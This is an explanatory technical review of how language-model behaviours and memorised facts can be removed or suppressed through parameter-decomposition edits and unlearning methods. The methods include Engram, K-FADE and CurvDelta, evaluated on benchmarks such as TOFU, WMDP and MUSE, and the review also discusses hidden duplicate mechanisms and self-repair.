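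The swap works only if v₁ responds to the numpy prompt and little else, and if later layers treat u₂ as a signal for "pd" even when it appears after numpy. Deleting a component tests only whether the output depends on it. Training never tests whether components can be swapped, because it only scales them down.

The researchers tried only these two pairs, which they had picked beforehand as promising candidates. This makes the result more credible than if they had selected two successes from many attempts. But two pairs from one block, for one pair of completions, are too few to show how often such a swap would work.

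### A model that only writes CSS

If the 1,638 subcomponents that tPD found for CSS capture how the four-block model predicts CSS, the model should still predict it with only those subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this by removing the rest of the weights and running the model on a range of programming languages and on English Wikipedia text.

On CSS, the average KL divergence from the original model was about 0.6. On every other language it was at least 2, and the model tended to predict a single token, "the" for English and "count" for Python. Some collapse outside CSS is expected because the researchers had removed most of what the model uses there. The CSS score is more informative, and it isn't especially close to zero. In the two-token example, a divergence of 0.6 means the favoured token falls from 90% to about 38%. An average of 0.6 could also come from many nearly unchanged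 predictions and a few very bad ones. The test data may explain some of the difference, since the researchers trained on CSS from the Pile with the comments removed and tested on a different collection of code.

Removing CSS from the model is harder than isolating it. Many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also active on other text, so deleting them all would do widespread damage. Vigouroux and Sharkey made a shortlist of subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely on the rest of the Pile, then inspected these by hand. They describe three in detail:

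- One in the first block helps to predict the hyphen after a keyword.
- One in the last block helps to predict the unit after a number, such as "px" or "%".
- Another in the last block is active on the spaces that indent CSS code, but not on indentation in Python.

Deleting any one of these made the model's predictions worse on CSS and left them unchanged on other languages. The hyphen subcomponent was also active in some HTML and Python files, but only where they contained snippets of CSS, so its activity depends on the code, not the type of file. Vigouroux and Sharkey conjecture that these subcomponents carry some information about being in a CSS context, but have not worked out how.

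Each measurement is of a single deletion, which affects a small detail of CSS. The measurements are good evidence that the model has components specific to CSS, but they do not show that someone could remove its ability to write CSS, which would mean deleting many components together.

### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

Bushnaq and colleagues rewired a single subcomponent by hand to make the four-block model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". The edit has to depend on context, and can't simply make the model put "o" after every colon, because colons, equals signs and the letter X are common in other text.

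In the matrix that leads out of the third block's MLP, they found six subcomponents that are active on the first character of an emoticon and barely active elsewhere, even on the same characters. They chose one and replaced what it writes. The new output used the unembedding direction for "o", which is the direction in the model's final layer that raises the logit of that token. If û is this direction scaled to length 1, the edited matrix is

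W′ = W − (u + αû) v^T

where α sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting u v^T deletes the original subcomponent, and subtracting αû v^T puts the new one in its place. The second term has a minus sign because v·x is negative on emoticons for this subcomponent. If v·x is −2 and α is 3, the new component contributes 6û, which pushes the model towards "o".

They compared the edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that trains a low-rank matrix and adds it to the original weights. The LoRAs changed the same weight matrix as the edit. They trained the LoRAs by rewarding the prediction of "o" after an emoticon's first character and penalising any change to the predictions on the 20 tokens before and after. They trained one set of LoRAs on 10 examples and another on 947.

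Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects on those surrounding tokens in 50 new examples and on text in general. Even the LoRAs trained on 10 examples did less damage to the surrounding tokens than the manual edit did, but they did more damage to text in general. The LoRAs trained on 947 examples did less damage than the manual edit to both. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says the manual edit's side effects are about as low as fine-tuning's, but acknowledges a gap in performance.

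The manual edit was the first technique the researchers tried, and they suggest ways to improve it. The fourth block comes between the edited matrix and the output, so it may react to the added direction. A better edit might use a direction that still raises the logit of "o" but disturbs this block as little as possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues measure success by the average probability of "o" on tokens where the subcomponent is active, so an emoticon that fails to activate it does not count against the edit. They also found the LoRAs' training examples by looking for tokens where the subcomponent mattered. They conclude that editing components may be useful when labelled examples are hard to obtain. The experiment also suggests using the decomposition to find examples and then fine-tuning the model on them in the ordinary way.

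This edit tests less of the component than the numpy swap does. It shows that v responds to emoticons and to little else, but it gives almost no evidence about what u did, because the new output came from the model's final layer. The swap also tested the write directions, since it used those of both components.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked, because they chose emoticons after seeing that a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them. A less selective test would edit many behaviours not chosen for convenience. Cao and colleagues describe a test of this kind, which draws its targets from a fixed pool of 600 features, or recognisable patterns in the model's activations. They delete the components linked to some of these features and measure the effects on a million tokens of text. The score is 1 if only the chosen features change and close to 0 if the deletion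 mostly disturbs others. They also compare each edit with a random one.

### Two athletes and their sports

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) tried to remove facts from GPT-2-small. They applied a modified form of SPD to just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and found 96 active subcomponents.

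Three of these stood out, all in the first block's MLP. Two were active only on parts of Bryant's name ("obe" and "Bryant"), and one only on "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith did not subtract the subcomponents themselves. They scaled the two directions of each to length 1, giving û and v̂, and removed whatever the original matrix transmits from one to the other:

W′ = W − (û^T W v̂) û v̂^T

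The matrix from the first section has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). If û and v̂ are both (1, 0), the number in brackets is the top-left entry, 3, and the edit changes only that entry to zero.

The edits greatly reduced the probability of the correct sport for the targeted athlete and had little effect on the other athlete. For Bryant, removing both components caused the largest reduction. Christensen and Smith think that "Kobe" alone suggests basketball, whereas "Tiger" is not usually a person's name.

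The edit for Woods worked in only one direction. The edited model still completed the prompt "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". This agrees with earlier research showing that language models store the two directions of a fact separately, so removing a fact completely would require finding and deleting both directions.

The researchers checked for side effects with 100 facts written by a language model and found that unrelated facts were largely unaffected. The facts they print include the sports of Serena Williams and Cristiano Ronaldo, but no other basketball players or golfers. Testing other players of the same sport would have been harder and would have shown whether the edit removed one person's link to basketball or damaged the model's use of basketball in general.

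This result seems to conflict with the experiment in which Vigouroux and Sharkey trained on only two prompts and got heavy side effects. They cite Christensen and Smith's work as the closest to their own and argue that its components are unconstrained outside the target sentences. The two side-effect tests differ, and 100 short facts are much less likely to expose damage than 100,000 tokens of varied text. The form of Christensen and Smith's edit may also limit side effects. Subtracting a component with large, arbitrary weights adds those weights to the model with their signs reversed. Their formula removes only what the original matrix contains along the two directions, which may be very little if the directions are arbitrary.

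Christensen and Smith also argue that editing a layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't store. Causal tracing corrupts the input, then restores the activations of one layer at a time to see which layers bring the answer back. On the two sentences, it pointed to all of the first six MLPs. But when they set the whole output of the most promising layer for editing to zero, the model still gave the right sport for Bryant. They conclude that the fact is not in that layer, which is reasonable, though other layers might have compensated for the loss. The same test can't confirm that the fact is in the first MLP, because removing that layer destroys the model's predictions altogether.

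### Suppressing German with one number

An exploratory hackathon project combined components with fine-tuning, aiming to destroy a model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. It used the same four-block model and VPD decomposition as the emoticon edit. The researcher trained only the factor that multiplies a component, leaving what the component reads and writes unchanged. A factor of 0 deletes the component, and a negative factor reverses its output.

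The researcher began with the 16 subcomponents that ranked highest for German. According to their automatically generated labels, 14 concerned foreign languages in general, and only one concerned German alone. The researcher therefore repeated the experiment with only that subcomponent, which is in the last block's attention, so training adjusted a single number.

The baseline was a LoRA on all 24 weight matrices, with about 55,000 trainable numbers at rank one and 221,000 at rank four. An edit succeeded if it raised the loss on German to about 10.8, the value for guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, and raised the loss on English by less than 0.1 (about 10% higher perplexity). The single-number edit succeeded with 4 tokens of German training text, while the LoRAs of both ranks needed 32.

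With all 16 subcomponents, the method did better than the rank-one LoRA when there was little German text, but the LoRA overtook it as the amount grew. The extra subcomponents also caused most of the damage to other languages.

| Edit | Effect on French and Spanish | Effect on Italian |
|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent, reversed | Almost none | Damaged |
| 16 subcomponents | Often destroyed | Often destroyed |
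| Rank-one LoRA on all matrices | Often destroyed | Often destroyed |
| Rank-one LoRA on the subcomponent's matrix only | Large damage | Large damage |

The LoRA in the last row could change the same matrix as the single subcomponent but did much more harm, so choosing the right matrix was not enough to protect the other languages. A closer look at the text on which the subcomponent is active suggested that, despite its label, the subcomponent isn't purely German, which likely explains the damage to Italian.

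The researcher meant to preserve everything except German but mistakenly penalised only damage to English. Editing the subcomponent spared French and Spanish anyway, which is a useful safeguard when an editor forgets to protect something. But the mistake makes the comparison with the LoRAs less fair, since a LoRA trained to preserve French and Spanish might have done so.

The count of 4 training tokens also understates how much data the method used, because the decomposition and the labelling that identified the right subcomponent had already processed a great deal of German. The LoRAs did not benefit from either step.

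The best results came from negative factors, which reverse the subcomponent instead of just deleting it. The factor starts at 1 and has to pass through 0, which is deletion, to become negative. This suggests that deleting the subcomponent would not have raised the loss on German all the way to 10.8. A loss that high is also a strange target for forgetting. German text shares punctuation, numbers and names with English, so even a model that had never seen German would probably do better than uniform guessing. The reversed subcomponent disrupts the model's predictions on German, which is different from removing what the model had learned.

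## Component edits that start from examples of what to forget

In most of the experiments so far, researchers split up a model's weights and then looked for the components behind one behaviour. Other methods skip this search and, like BSN, start from a forget set and usually a retain set, an approach known as machine unlearning. BSN learns its mask through many training steps, whereas the methods below calculate the weight change, or the limits on it, from statistics such as activations, gradients and curvature.

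### A benchmark of invented authors

TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark, consists of questions and answers about fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget 5% or 10% of them. They also fine-tune a second copy on only the remaining authors, to show what successful forgetting would look like. Such a reference is rarely available for text from a model's original training data, because retraining a large model from scratch costs too much.

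McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, explain the benchmark's two main scores. The first, forget quality, is built on the truth ratio, which for each question is

(average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of the correct answer)

Each probability is a per-token average (a geometric mean), so long answers don't score lower just for being long. If the correct answer gets 0.8 and the wrong ones average 0.2, the ratio is 0.25. A model that never saw the author should favour the correct answer much less, so its ratio should be higher. A statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) compares the edited model's ratios on all the forget questions with the retrained model's. Forget quality is the p-value of this test. A value near 1 means the two models' ratios are hard to distinguish, and a tiny value means they clearly differ.

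The second score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so one very low measurement lowers it sharply.

### Splitting a matrix by its share of the activations

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, compute the component to remove with a single formula. An engram is neuroscientists' word for the physical trace of a memory. For a weight matrix W, let Σ⁺ be the sum of x x^T over all the activations x that enter W on the forget set, and let Σ⁻ be the same sum over the retain set. The component is

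W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)^†

and the edited matrix is W − αW⁺, where α is the strength of the edit. The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, which acts like an ordinary inverse along directions that the activations use and is zero along the rest.

The formula comes from two demands. On forget inputs, W⁺ should write what W writes, so that subtracting it leaves nothing. On retain inputs, it should write nothing. If X⁺ and X⁻ hold the two sets of activations as columns, W⁺ should minimise

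‖(W⁺ − W) X⁺‖² + ‖W⁺ X⁻‖²

and the formula is the exact least-squares answer. Kwon and colleagues state the result as if the second term had to be exactly zero, but the formula doesn't guarantee this when the two sets share directions. They describe it more accurately elsewhere as a soft filter.

Take the matrix W from the first section again, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Suppose the squared activations along the first input coordinate add up to 9 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and along the second to 1 and 99, with no correlation between the coordinates. The forget set's shares are then 9/10 and 1/100, so the formula takes 90% of the first column and 1% of the second:

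```
   W            W⁺           W − W⁺
 [3 1]      [2.7 0.01]     [0.3 0.99]
 [1 3]      [0.9 0.03]     [0.1 2.97]
```

The shares are computed from totals, so they depend on the relative size of the two sets. If the forget set supplies 10% of the tokens and both sets use a direction equally per token, the forget set's share of that direction is 10%. An edit with α = 1 then weakens W's response to inputs along that direction by a tenth, even though the direction is not specific to the forget set.

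An editor can also divide the data into several subjects and compute one component for each. These components add up to W, except in directions absent from the activations. The editor can then remove any combination of subjects by subtracting their components from W, without another pass over the data.

The formula depends only on the matrix's inputs. The curvature edit deletes pairs of input and output directions, while this one scales down input directions and everything W outputs in response to them. It therefore cannot separate two behaviours within a matrix if they use the same inputs, even if their outputs differ.

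Subtracting W⁺ is meant to make the matrix output zero on forget inputs, not to return it to its state before it learned them. Kwon and colleagues tried to restore that earlier state on TOFU by applying the formula only to the weight changes from fine-tuning, and the result was much worse. They explain that editing one layer changes the activations entering the next, so the correct target for the next layer changes too. A target of zero stays the same whatever the earlier edits do, so the formula can be applied to all layers at once.

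### How far the subtraction gets on TOFU

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, on TOFU, then removed what it had learned about 10% of the authors in that dataset. They compared their edit with several methods that train the model to forget. The table includes the two training methods with the highest overall scores, AltPO and SimNPO, and an older formula called Unified Concept Editing (UCE).

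| Method | Overall | Memorisation | Utility | Privacy | Exact memorisation (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram, α = 0.6 everywhere | 0.698 | 0.918 | 0.880 | 0.483 | 0.007 |
| Engram, adaptive α | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.028 |
| UCE | 0.659 | 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.418 | 0.135 |
| AltPO | 0.955 | 0.925 | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.095 |
| SimNPO | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.971 | 0.923 | 0.104 |

The last column measures how many tokens of the model's answers match the originals. It is rescaled so that the retrained model, which never saw these authors, scores 0 and the unedited model scores 1. At 0.028, the edited model's match rate is almost the same as the retrained model's. Forget quality is also high with adaptive strengths, at about 0.86, compared with 4 × 10⁻²² before the edit.

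The edit does less well on privacy. The privacy score comes from four membership inference attacks, which use a model's probabilities to try to detect whether it was trained on a text. A perfect score means that the attacks can't distinguish the edited model from the retrained one on the forgotten authors. Against the most successful attack, the edit with adaptive strengths scores 0.48, which corresponds to an AUC (the attack's chance of ranking a random pair correctly) of about 0.76 or 0.24, where 0.5 would be guessing. A plausible reason is that the edit silences matrices on the forgotten material, whereas the retrained model processes it like any other unfamiliar text.

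The adaptive version sets α separately for each matrix, in proportion to the size of W⁺ relative to W. By this measure, the forgotten material is concentrated in the MLP gate matrices and in the query and key matrices, which determine the earlier tokens an attention layer draws on. Editing only these three kinds of matrix gave an overall score of 0.819, the same as editing every matrix, while editing only the others gave 0.238.

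Kwon and colleagues conclude that the memory is located there, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In a Llama model, the gate and up matrices of an MLP receive the same activations, so the filter Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)^† is identical for both. Any difference in the size of W⁺ between them comes from how their weights line up with the filter's directions, not from differences in the forget data. The test also appears to use the adaptive strengths. If so, leaving out those three kinds of matrix leaves only weak edits, which would reduce forgetting wherever the memory was.

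Adaptive strength also accounts for most of the method's lead over UCE. With the same strength everywhere, the method scores 0.698, only 0.039 above UCE. Kwon and colleagues instead suspect that the main cause of UCE's lower score is the small constant it adds to every direction before inverting, which is the only difference between the two formulas.

Kwon and colleagues used the same subtraction to remove each of 100 classes in turn from a ResNet-18 image classifier, with little effect on the other classes. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points on classes from the same broader group, such as oak trees after the removal of maple trees, and hardly changed on classes outside that group.

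### Setting single weights to zero

Zeroing one entry of a weight matrix is also a rank-one deletion. The deleted component reads one coordinate of the input and writes to one coordinate of the output. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) chose such entries by their influence on memorised passages in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters and public training checkpoints.

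To calculate each weight's influence, the method simulates a training step on a memorised passage at each checkpoint. It multiplies the slope of the loss on that passage with respect to the weight by the amount the step moves the weight. A strongly negative product means moving this weight helped the model learn the passage. The method adds up these products over 64 memorised passages and all checkpoints so far, then sets the weights with the most negative totals to zero in the final model. The 64 passages are the forget set, and no retain set limits which weights are set to zero.

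A passage counts as extractable if the model recites it in the usual prefix test, here with a 32-token prefix and a 32-token suffix. With influences from only the first 2,000 training steps, deleting the top 0.02% of the eligible weights, or at most about 200,000, brings the number of extractable passages close to zero. The paper labels this set "top-0.0002" and describes such sets as "top-K%", but its appendix defines the number as a fraction, not a percentage. With influences from later in training, deleting a tenth as many weights is enough.

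Eichin and colleagues also measured the loss on 64 passages, each 64 tokens long, that the model had not memorised. They report that the largest deletions break the model and that the smaller ones change this loss by less than 0.1, or about 10% in perplexity. They don't say which group the deletion of 0.02% belongs to. The sample is small for finding side effects, and they acknowledge that the effects on other predictions are unclear.

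The influence score measures how far training moved a weight, but deletion sets the weight to zero, so the score may not predict the effect of deleting it. For example, embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to vectors, had high influence scores, but deleting them damaged the model's performance on unmemorised text as well as on the memorised passages. Eichin and colleagues therefore excluded embeddings from the later deletions.

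Most of the remaining deleted weights were in attention layers, so the researchers tried removing single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Removing the first head in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 passages extractable and raised the loss on the other text by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity. This head probably does something needed to recite any long passage, such as processing the preceding words, because one first-layer head is unlikely to store dozens of unrelated passages. The same could be true of some of the individually deleted weights, because the only memorised text in the test was the 64 passages used to select them. The researchers found no single head with this effect in models with 1.4 billion or more parameters.

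### Uphill steps that spare the retain set

An editor can add a change to the weights that suppresses the stored material, instead of finding the material and deleting it. The simplest way is gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set fastest. This method ignores what else depends on those weights.

K-FADE, the method of McKinney and colleagues, looks for the step that raises the forget loss most for a given change on the retain set. It predicts that change with the earlier estimate of KL divergence, ½ δ^T F δ, and computes the Fisher matrix F on the retain set. If g is the slope of the forget loss, the best direction is

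(F + λI)⁻¹ g

This is a Gauss–Newton step, which divides the slope by the curvature along each eigenvector of F. The small constant λ, called damping, prevents enormous steps where the curvature is almost zero. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out damping.

| Direction | Slope of forget loss | Curvature on retain set | Gradient ascent | Gauss–Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
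| Second | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The last two columns give only the relative sizes of the steps. If an editor scales each step to give a predicted KL divergence of 0.01 on the retain set, gradient ascent raises the forget loss by about 0.18 and the Gauss–Newton step raises it by about 0.47. Most of the Gauss–Newton step is along the flat direction.

K-FADE estimates F with K-FAC, or with a corrected version called EK-FAC. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's components but measures the average squared gradient along each one directly, instead of multiplying two separate averages. In the earlier example of a component used on one token in 1,000, EK-FAC would give the exact curvature of 0.1 instead of K-FAC's 0.0001, so it should protect rare skills better if they occur in the retain set. In a TOFU test on Phi-1.5, a smaller model, the two versions did about equally well. An estimate that treats each weight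 separately also reached high forget quality eventually, but it did much more damage to other behaviour.

Kwon and colleagues show that the engram formula is the same kind of step if the forget objective is to shrink W's outputs on the forget set and a constant replaces K-FAC's output factor. They include forget inputs in the curvature, but McKinney and colleagues found that including the forget set generally makes K-FADE less specific.

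On TOFU, McKinney and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B in a single step, changing only its MLP matrices. When they removed 10% of the dataset's authors, forget quality was 0.85 and model utility was 0.57, compared with a utility of 0.61 for the retrained model. SimNPO scored 0.02 on forget quality and 0.52 on utility. For each method they report the run with the highest product of the two scores, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

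The utility score doesn't show a large loss on the invented authors that the model was supposed to keep. K-FADE scored 0.52 on these authors and the retrained model scored 0.98 on ROUGE, which measures how closely answers match the originals by counting overlapping words. On real authors and general facts, the edited model was within 0.04 of the retrained one, so the damage was greatest on the material most similar to the forget set.

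Forget quality also misses some failures because it relies on the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of answers written in advance, not the text the model generates. After K-FADE removed 5% of the authors, with a forget quality of 0.87, the model answered a question about one of them by repeating her first name, whereas the retrained model gave a fluent wrong answer.

McKinney and colleagues also tried to suppress hazardous knowledge that Zephyr-7B had learned in its original training. They took eight steps, four for biology and four for computer security. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests for hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. There was no retrained model to compare with, so success meant accuracy close to guessing (25%).

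| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP security | MMLU, general knowledge | KL divergence on other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 0.029 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.067 |

RMU and ELM are rival methods that train the model with a special loss. All three methods suppress the answers about equally, but K-FADE changes other output least. The last column averages over the model's responses to 30,000 general instructions, none of which K-FADE used to estimate curvature. A few responses change drastically, mostly those that mention viruses, hacking or computer security, where the model can produce gibberish. Fine-tuning can also bring the suppressed knowledge back.

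### Deleting from flat directions and writing into them

K-FADE favours flat directions, while the method in *CurvDelta*, also called CurvDelta, restricts the weight change to directions that are flat on the retain set. It can fine-tune a model on any unlearning objective.

CurvDelta writes new weights and the curvature edit deletes old ones using the same estimate, ½ δ^T F δ. Each eigenvector of F contributes half its curvature times the square of the movement along it. Movement along a very flat direction therefore adds little to the estimate, whether it removes an old weight or writes a new one.

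The worked example of the curvature edit had eigenvalues of 4 and 1 on the output side and 10 and 0.5 on the input side. CurvDelta treats each side separately, excluding the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues until those eigenvalues add up to a set fraction of the side's total. With a fraction of 0.8, this excludes the first eigenvector on each side. CurvDelta can then change only u₂v₂^T, which has a curvature of 0.5 and is also the first component the curvature edit deletes.

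| Change | Curvature | Size of change | Predicted KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the coefficient of u₂v₂^T, which is 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Write a small change along u₂v₂^T | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Write the same change along u₁v₁^T | 40 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The existing weight determines the size of a deletion, but a written change can be smaller. The curvature edit works only if memorised text depends on flat directions. CurvDelta doesn't need this assumption, because the forget set determines what to write and flatness only limits the damage to other behaviour. CurvDelta can suppress the effect of the original memory while leaving it in place.

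Writing into flat directions can still damage rare facts and sums, as the curvature edit did. The CurvDelta paper also tests its method for teaching models new skills, and the results suggest that the damage can be smaller. Training Llama-2-7B on code with CurvDelta lowered its TriviaQA score only from 64.4% to 63.1%. Training it on maths lowered the score to 58.7%, compared with 44.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

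A control experiment on TOFU supports the choice to edit along low-curvature directions. The researchers compared the low-curvature space with two others of the same size, one made of high-curvature directions and one of random directions. At the highest learning rate, edits in either alternative reduced the model's utility and still produced less forgetting than edits in the low-curvature space.

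Restricting the gradient is less effective than restricting the weight change itself. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry of the gradient by a different amount, which can push the weights out of the permitted space. CurvDelta avoids this by projecting the accumulated change at every step, which improved both forgetting and utility in a direct comparison.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the SimNPO objective, forgetting 10% of TOFU's authors gave these results.

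| Model | Forget quality | Probability of the forgotten answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | about 10⁻²⁷ | 99.2% | 62.7 |
| Retrained | reference | 10.6% | 64.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.04 | 14.4% | 38.9 |
| CurvDelta | 0.08 | 6.5% | 63.2 |

CurvDelta's main advantage here is higher utility, since both methods have low forget quality. It also gives the forgotten answers a lower probability than the model retrained without them does, so it suppresses them more than it would by only removing the effect of training on them.

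On MUSE, a benchmark that includes removing books from a model, CurvDelta lowered the score for verbatim recitation from 99.7 to 11.6, compared with 14.2 for a retrained model. But the score for knowledge of the material to be kept fell from 69.1 to 55.8, while the retrained model scored 68.6. The claim in the paper's abstract that retention comes close to retraining therefore holds for TOFU but not for MUSE.

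*CurvDelta* also gives a preservation guarantee, based on the bound given earlier. But the guarantee applies to the quadratic approximation, and the KL divergence measured after full training was larger than the approximation predicted. The measured and predicted values rose and fell together as the researchers changed the settings, so the bound is more useful for comparing edits than for limiting how large the divergence can be.

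### What each method needs and costs

The table compares the methods on the task of forgetting 10% of TOFU's authors. Utility is a percentage of the retrained model's.

| Method and model | What it needs | Forget quality | Utility | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram, adaptive (1B) | Activations on forget and retain sets | 0.86 | 87% | One forward pass and a matrix formula, about 2 minutes |
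| K-FADE (7B) | Forget-set gradients and retain-set curvature | 0.85 | 93% | Estimating curvature, which can take as long as retraining on TOFU |
| CurvDelta (8B) | Forget-set training and retain-set curvature | 0.08 | 98% | Estimating curvature, then fine-tuning |
| Deleting single weights (1B) | Memorised passages and training checkpoints | Not tested | Not tested | Simulated training steps at many checkpoints |

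Kwon and colleagues estimate that training a one-billion-parameter model to forget takes about 30 times as much computation as applying their formula. K-FADE and CurvDelta can reuse a curvature estimate across requests with different forget sets if the retain set stays the same, because the estimate depends on the model and the retain set. K-FADE can also use K-FAC or a smaller sample of retained text, which is faster and loses little.

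The forget quality figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and settings differ. SimNPO is a baseline in all three TOFU comparisons, and its forget quality is 0.81 with the 1B model, 0.02 with the 7B model and 0.04 with the 8B model. That range is as wide as the range of scores in the table.

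## Why an edit can miss part of a behaviour or spill over

Deleting a component removes a behaviour only if nothing else in the network can produce it. Some networks have two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, and parameter decomposition can miss one of them because it is optimised for explanations that use few components.

Suppose a small network reads "7 =" and has to predict "7". The 16 tokens in its vocabulary are the numbers from 1 to 15 and the equals sign. Two attention layers can each copy the number to the position where the network makes its prediction. Each layer adds 12 to the logit of the correct token, and all other logits are zero.

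| Layers that copy the number | Probability of the correct token | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Both | almost 100% | 0 |
| Either one alone | 99.99% | 0.0001 |
| Neither | 6.3% | 2.77 |

Now suppose that each of two layers has a component that does the copying. A decomposition that gives both components a causal importance of 1 incurs a penalty of two units. Giving one component a 1 and the other a 0 reduces the penalty to one unit and adds almost no error, even under the worst masks, because the component with an importance of 1 always stays on. The accurate decomposition with the lowest penalty therefore marks only one copying component as important. If an editor deletes that component, the other still works, and the network still predicts "7" with a probability of 99.99%.

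A decomposition can contain duplicate components even if its unneeded components must be removable in any combination. That rule catches pairs like C and −C, which an editor can remove together but not separately. With duplicates, an editor can remove either one but not both, so the decomposition satisfies the rule if it marks one of them as needed.

Vigouroux and Sharkey think the problem may be worse in targeted decomposition, which leaves the overlooked duplicate in the catch-all component, mixed with everything else in the matrix. A full decomposition may still list the duplicate as a separate subcomponent if the network needs it for some other input.

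Partial overlap also occurs in language models. In the second block of their four-block model, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent that is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems" and works with two key subcomponents. One of these responds to "it", and the other mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both help the model look back from the verb in "it is" to the word "it". Deleting only the "it" subcomponent would probably weaken this behaviour without removing it. Deleting the query subcomponent should disable both routes, but it would also remove the model's means of detecting "there is".

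### A test for hidden duplicates

Vigouroux and Sharkey check for hidden duplicates by deleting the same subcomponent from the full model and from the bare circuit, which contains only the subcomponents that the decomposition marks as active and excludes the catch-all components. If a duplicate exists, it can compensate for the deletion in the full model but not in the bare circuit, so the deletion should do more damage in the circuit.

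The damage from deleting a subcomponent can be measured as the increase in KL divergence from the original model, averaged over the inputs on which the subcomponent is active. If the deletion raises the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model but by more than 0.2 in the circuit alone, the subcomponent probably has a hidden duplicate. In the copying example, deleting the recorded subcomponent raises the divergence by 0.0001 in the full model and by about 2.77 in the circuit, so the test detects the duplicate.

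To check the test, they trained a network on this copying task, with two attention layers of one head each followed by a linear layer. At each training step, they switched off each attention layer with a probability of 0.4, always keeping at least one on, so the network had to learn to copy in both. The linear layer was always on and always necessary, so it was an example of a mechanism with no duplicate. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents, and the test flagged many of the ones it did record as having a hidden equivalent.

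On the 12-block model, the test gave no sign that the numpy and pandas decomposition had missed any duplicates. It did flag some subcomponents in the CSS decomposition, and Vigouroux and Sharkey treat this as preliminary evidence that redundant mechanisms remain in the catch-all components. Deleting every recorded CSS mechanism might therefore leave the model still able to predict some CSS.

The test is reliable only under two conditions, and few subcomponents meet both:

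- Deleting the subcomponent must do almost no damage in the full model. A larger disturbance derails the model, and the two divergences are then no longer comparable. For the numpy and pandas subcomponents, deletion often did more damage in the full model than in the bare circuit.
- Deleting it must do measurable damage in the bare circuit. Otherwise there is no loss for a duplicate to make up.

The test can miss weaker backups because it requires near-total compensation. Suppose the second copying layer adds only 2 to the correct logit instead of 12. Deleting the first layer's component then lowers the probability of the correct token to 33% and raises the divergence by about 1.1, far above the 0.1 limit, so the test would not flag the backup. But each wrong token has a probability of only about 4.5%, so the network would still produce the correct token under greedy decoding.

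For the numpy and pandas completions, the edits are better evidence than the test. Deleting the prompt-specific subcomponents removed each completion entirely, which should not happen if a working duplicate remained. No such check exists for CSS, because nobody has tried to delete all of the model's CSS mechanisms.

### Self-repair

Both layers in the copying network work all the time, but a backup can also be inactive until something else fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on a different prompt.

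When an attention layer that supported the model's top-ranked token was removed, a later attention layer often began to contribute more to the correct answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that token's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues had earlier seen backup attention heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla also showed backup behaviour but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would make backups useful, but they did not test this.

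In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head's output is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

Self-repair appeared in several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, making the correct token more likely than before. An edit that removes a behaviour on some inputs and leaves it intact on others can therefore appear, on average, to have weakened it across all of them.

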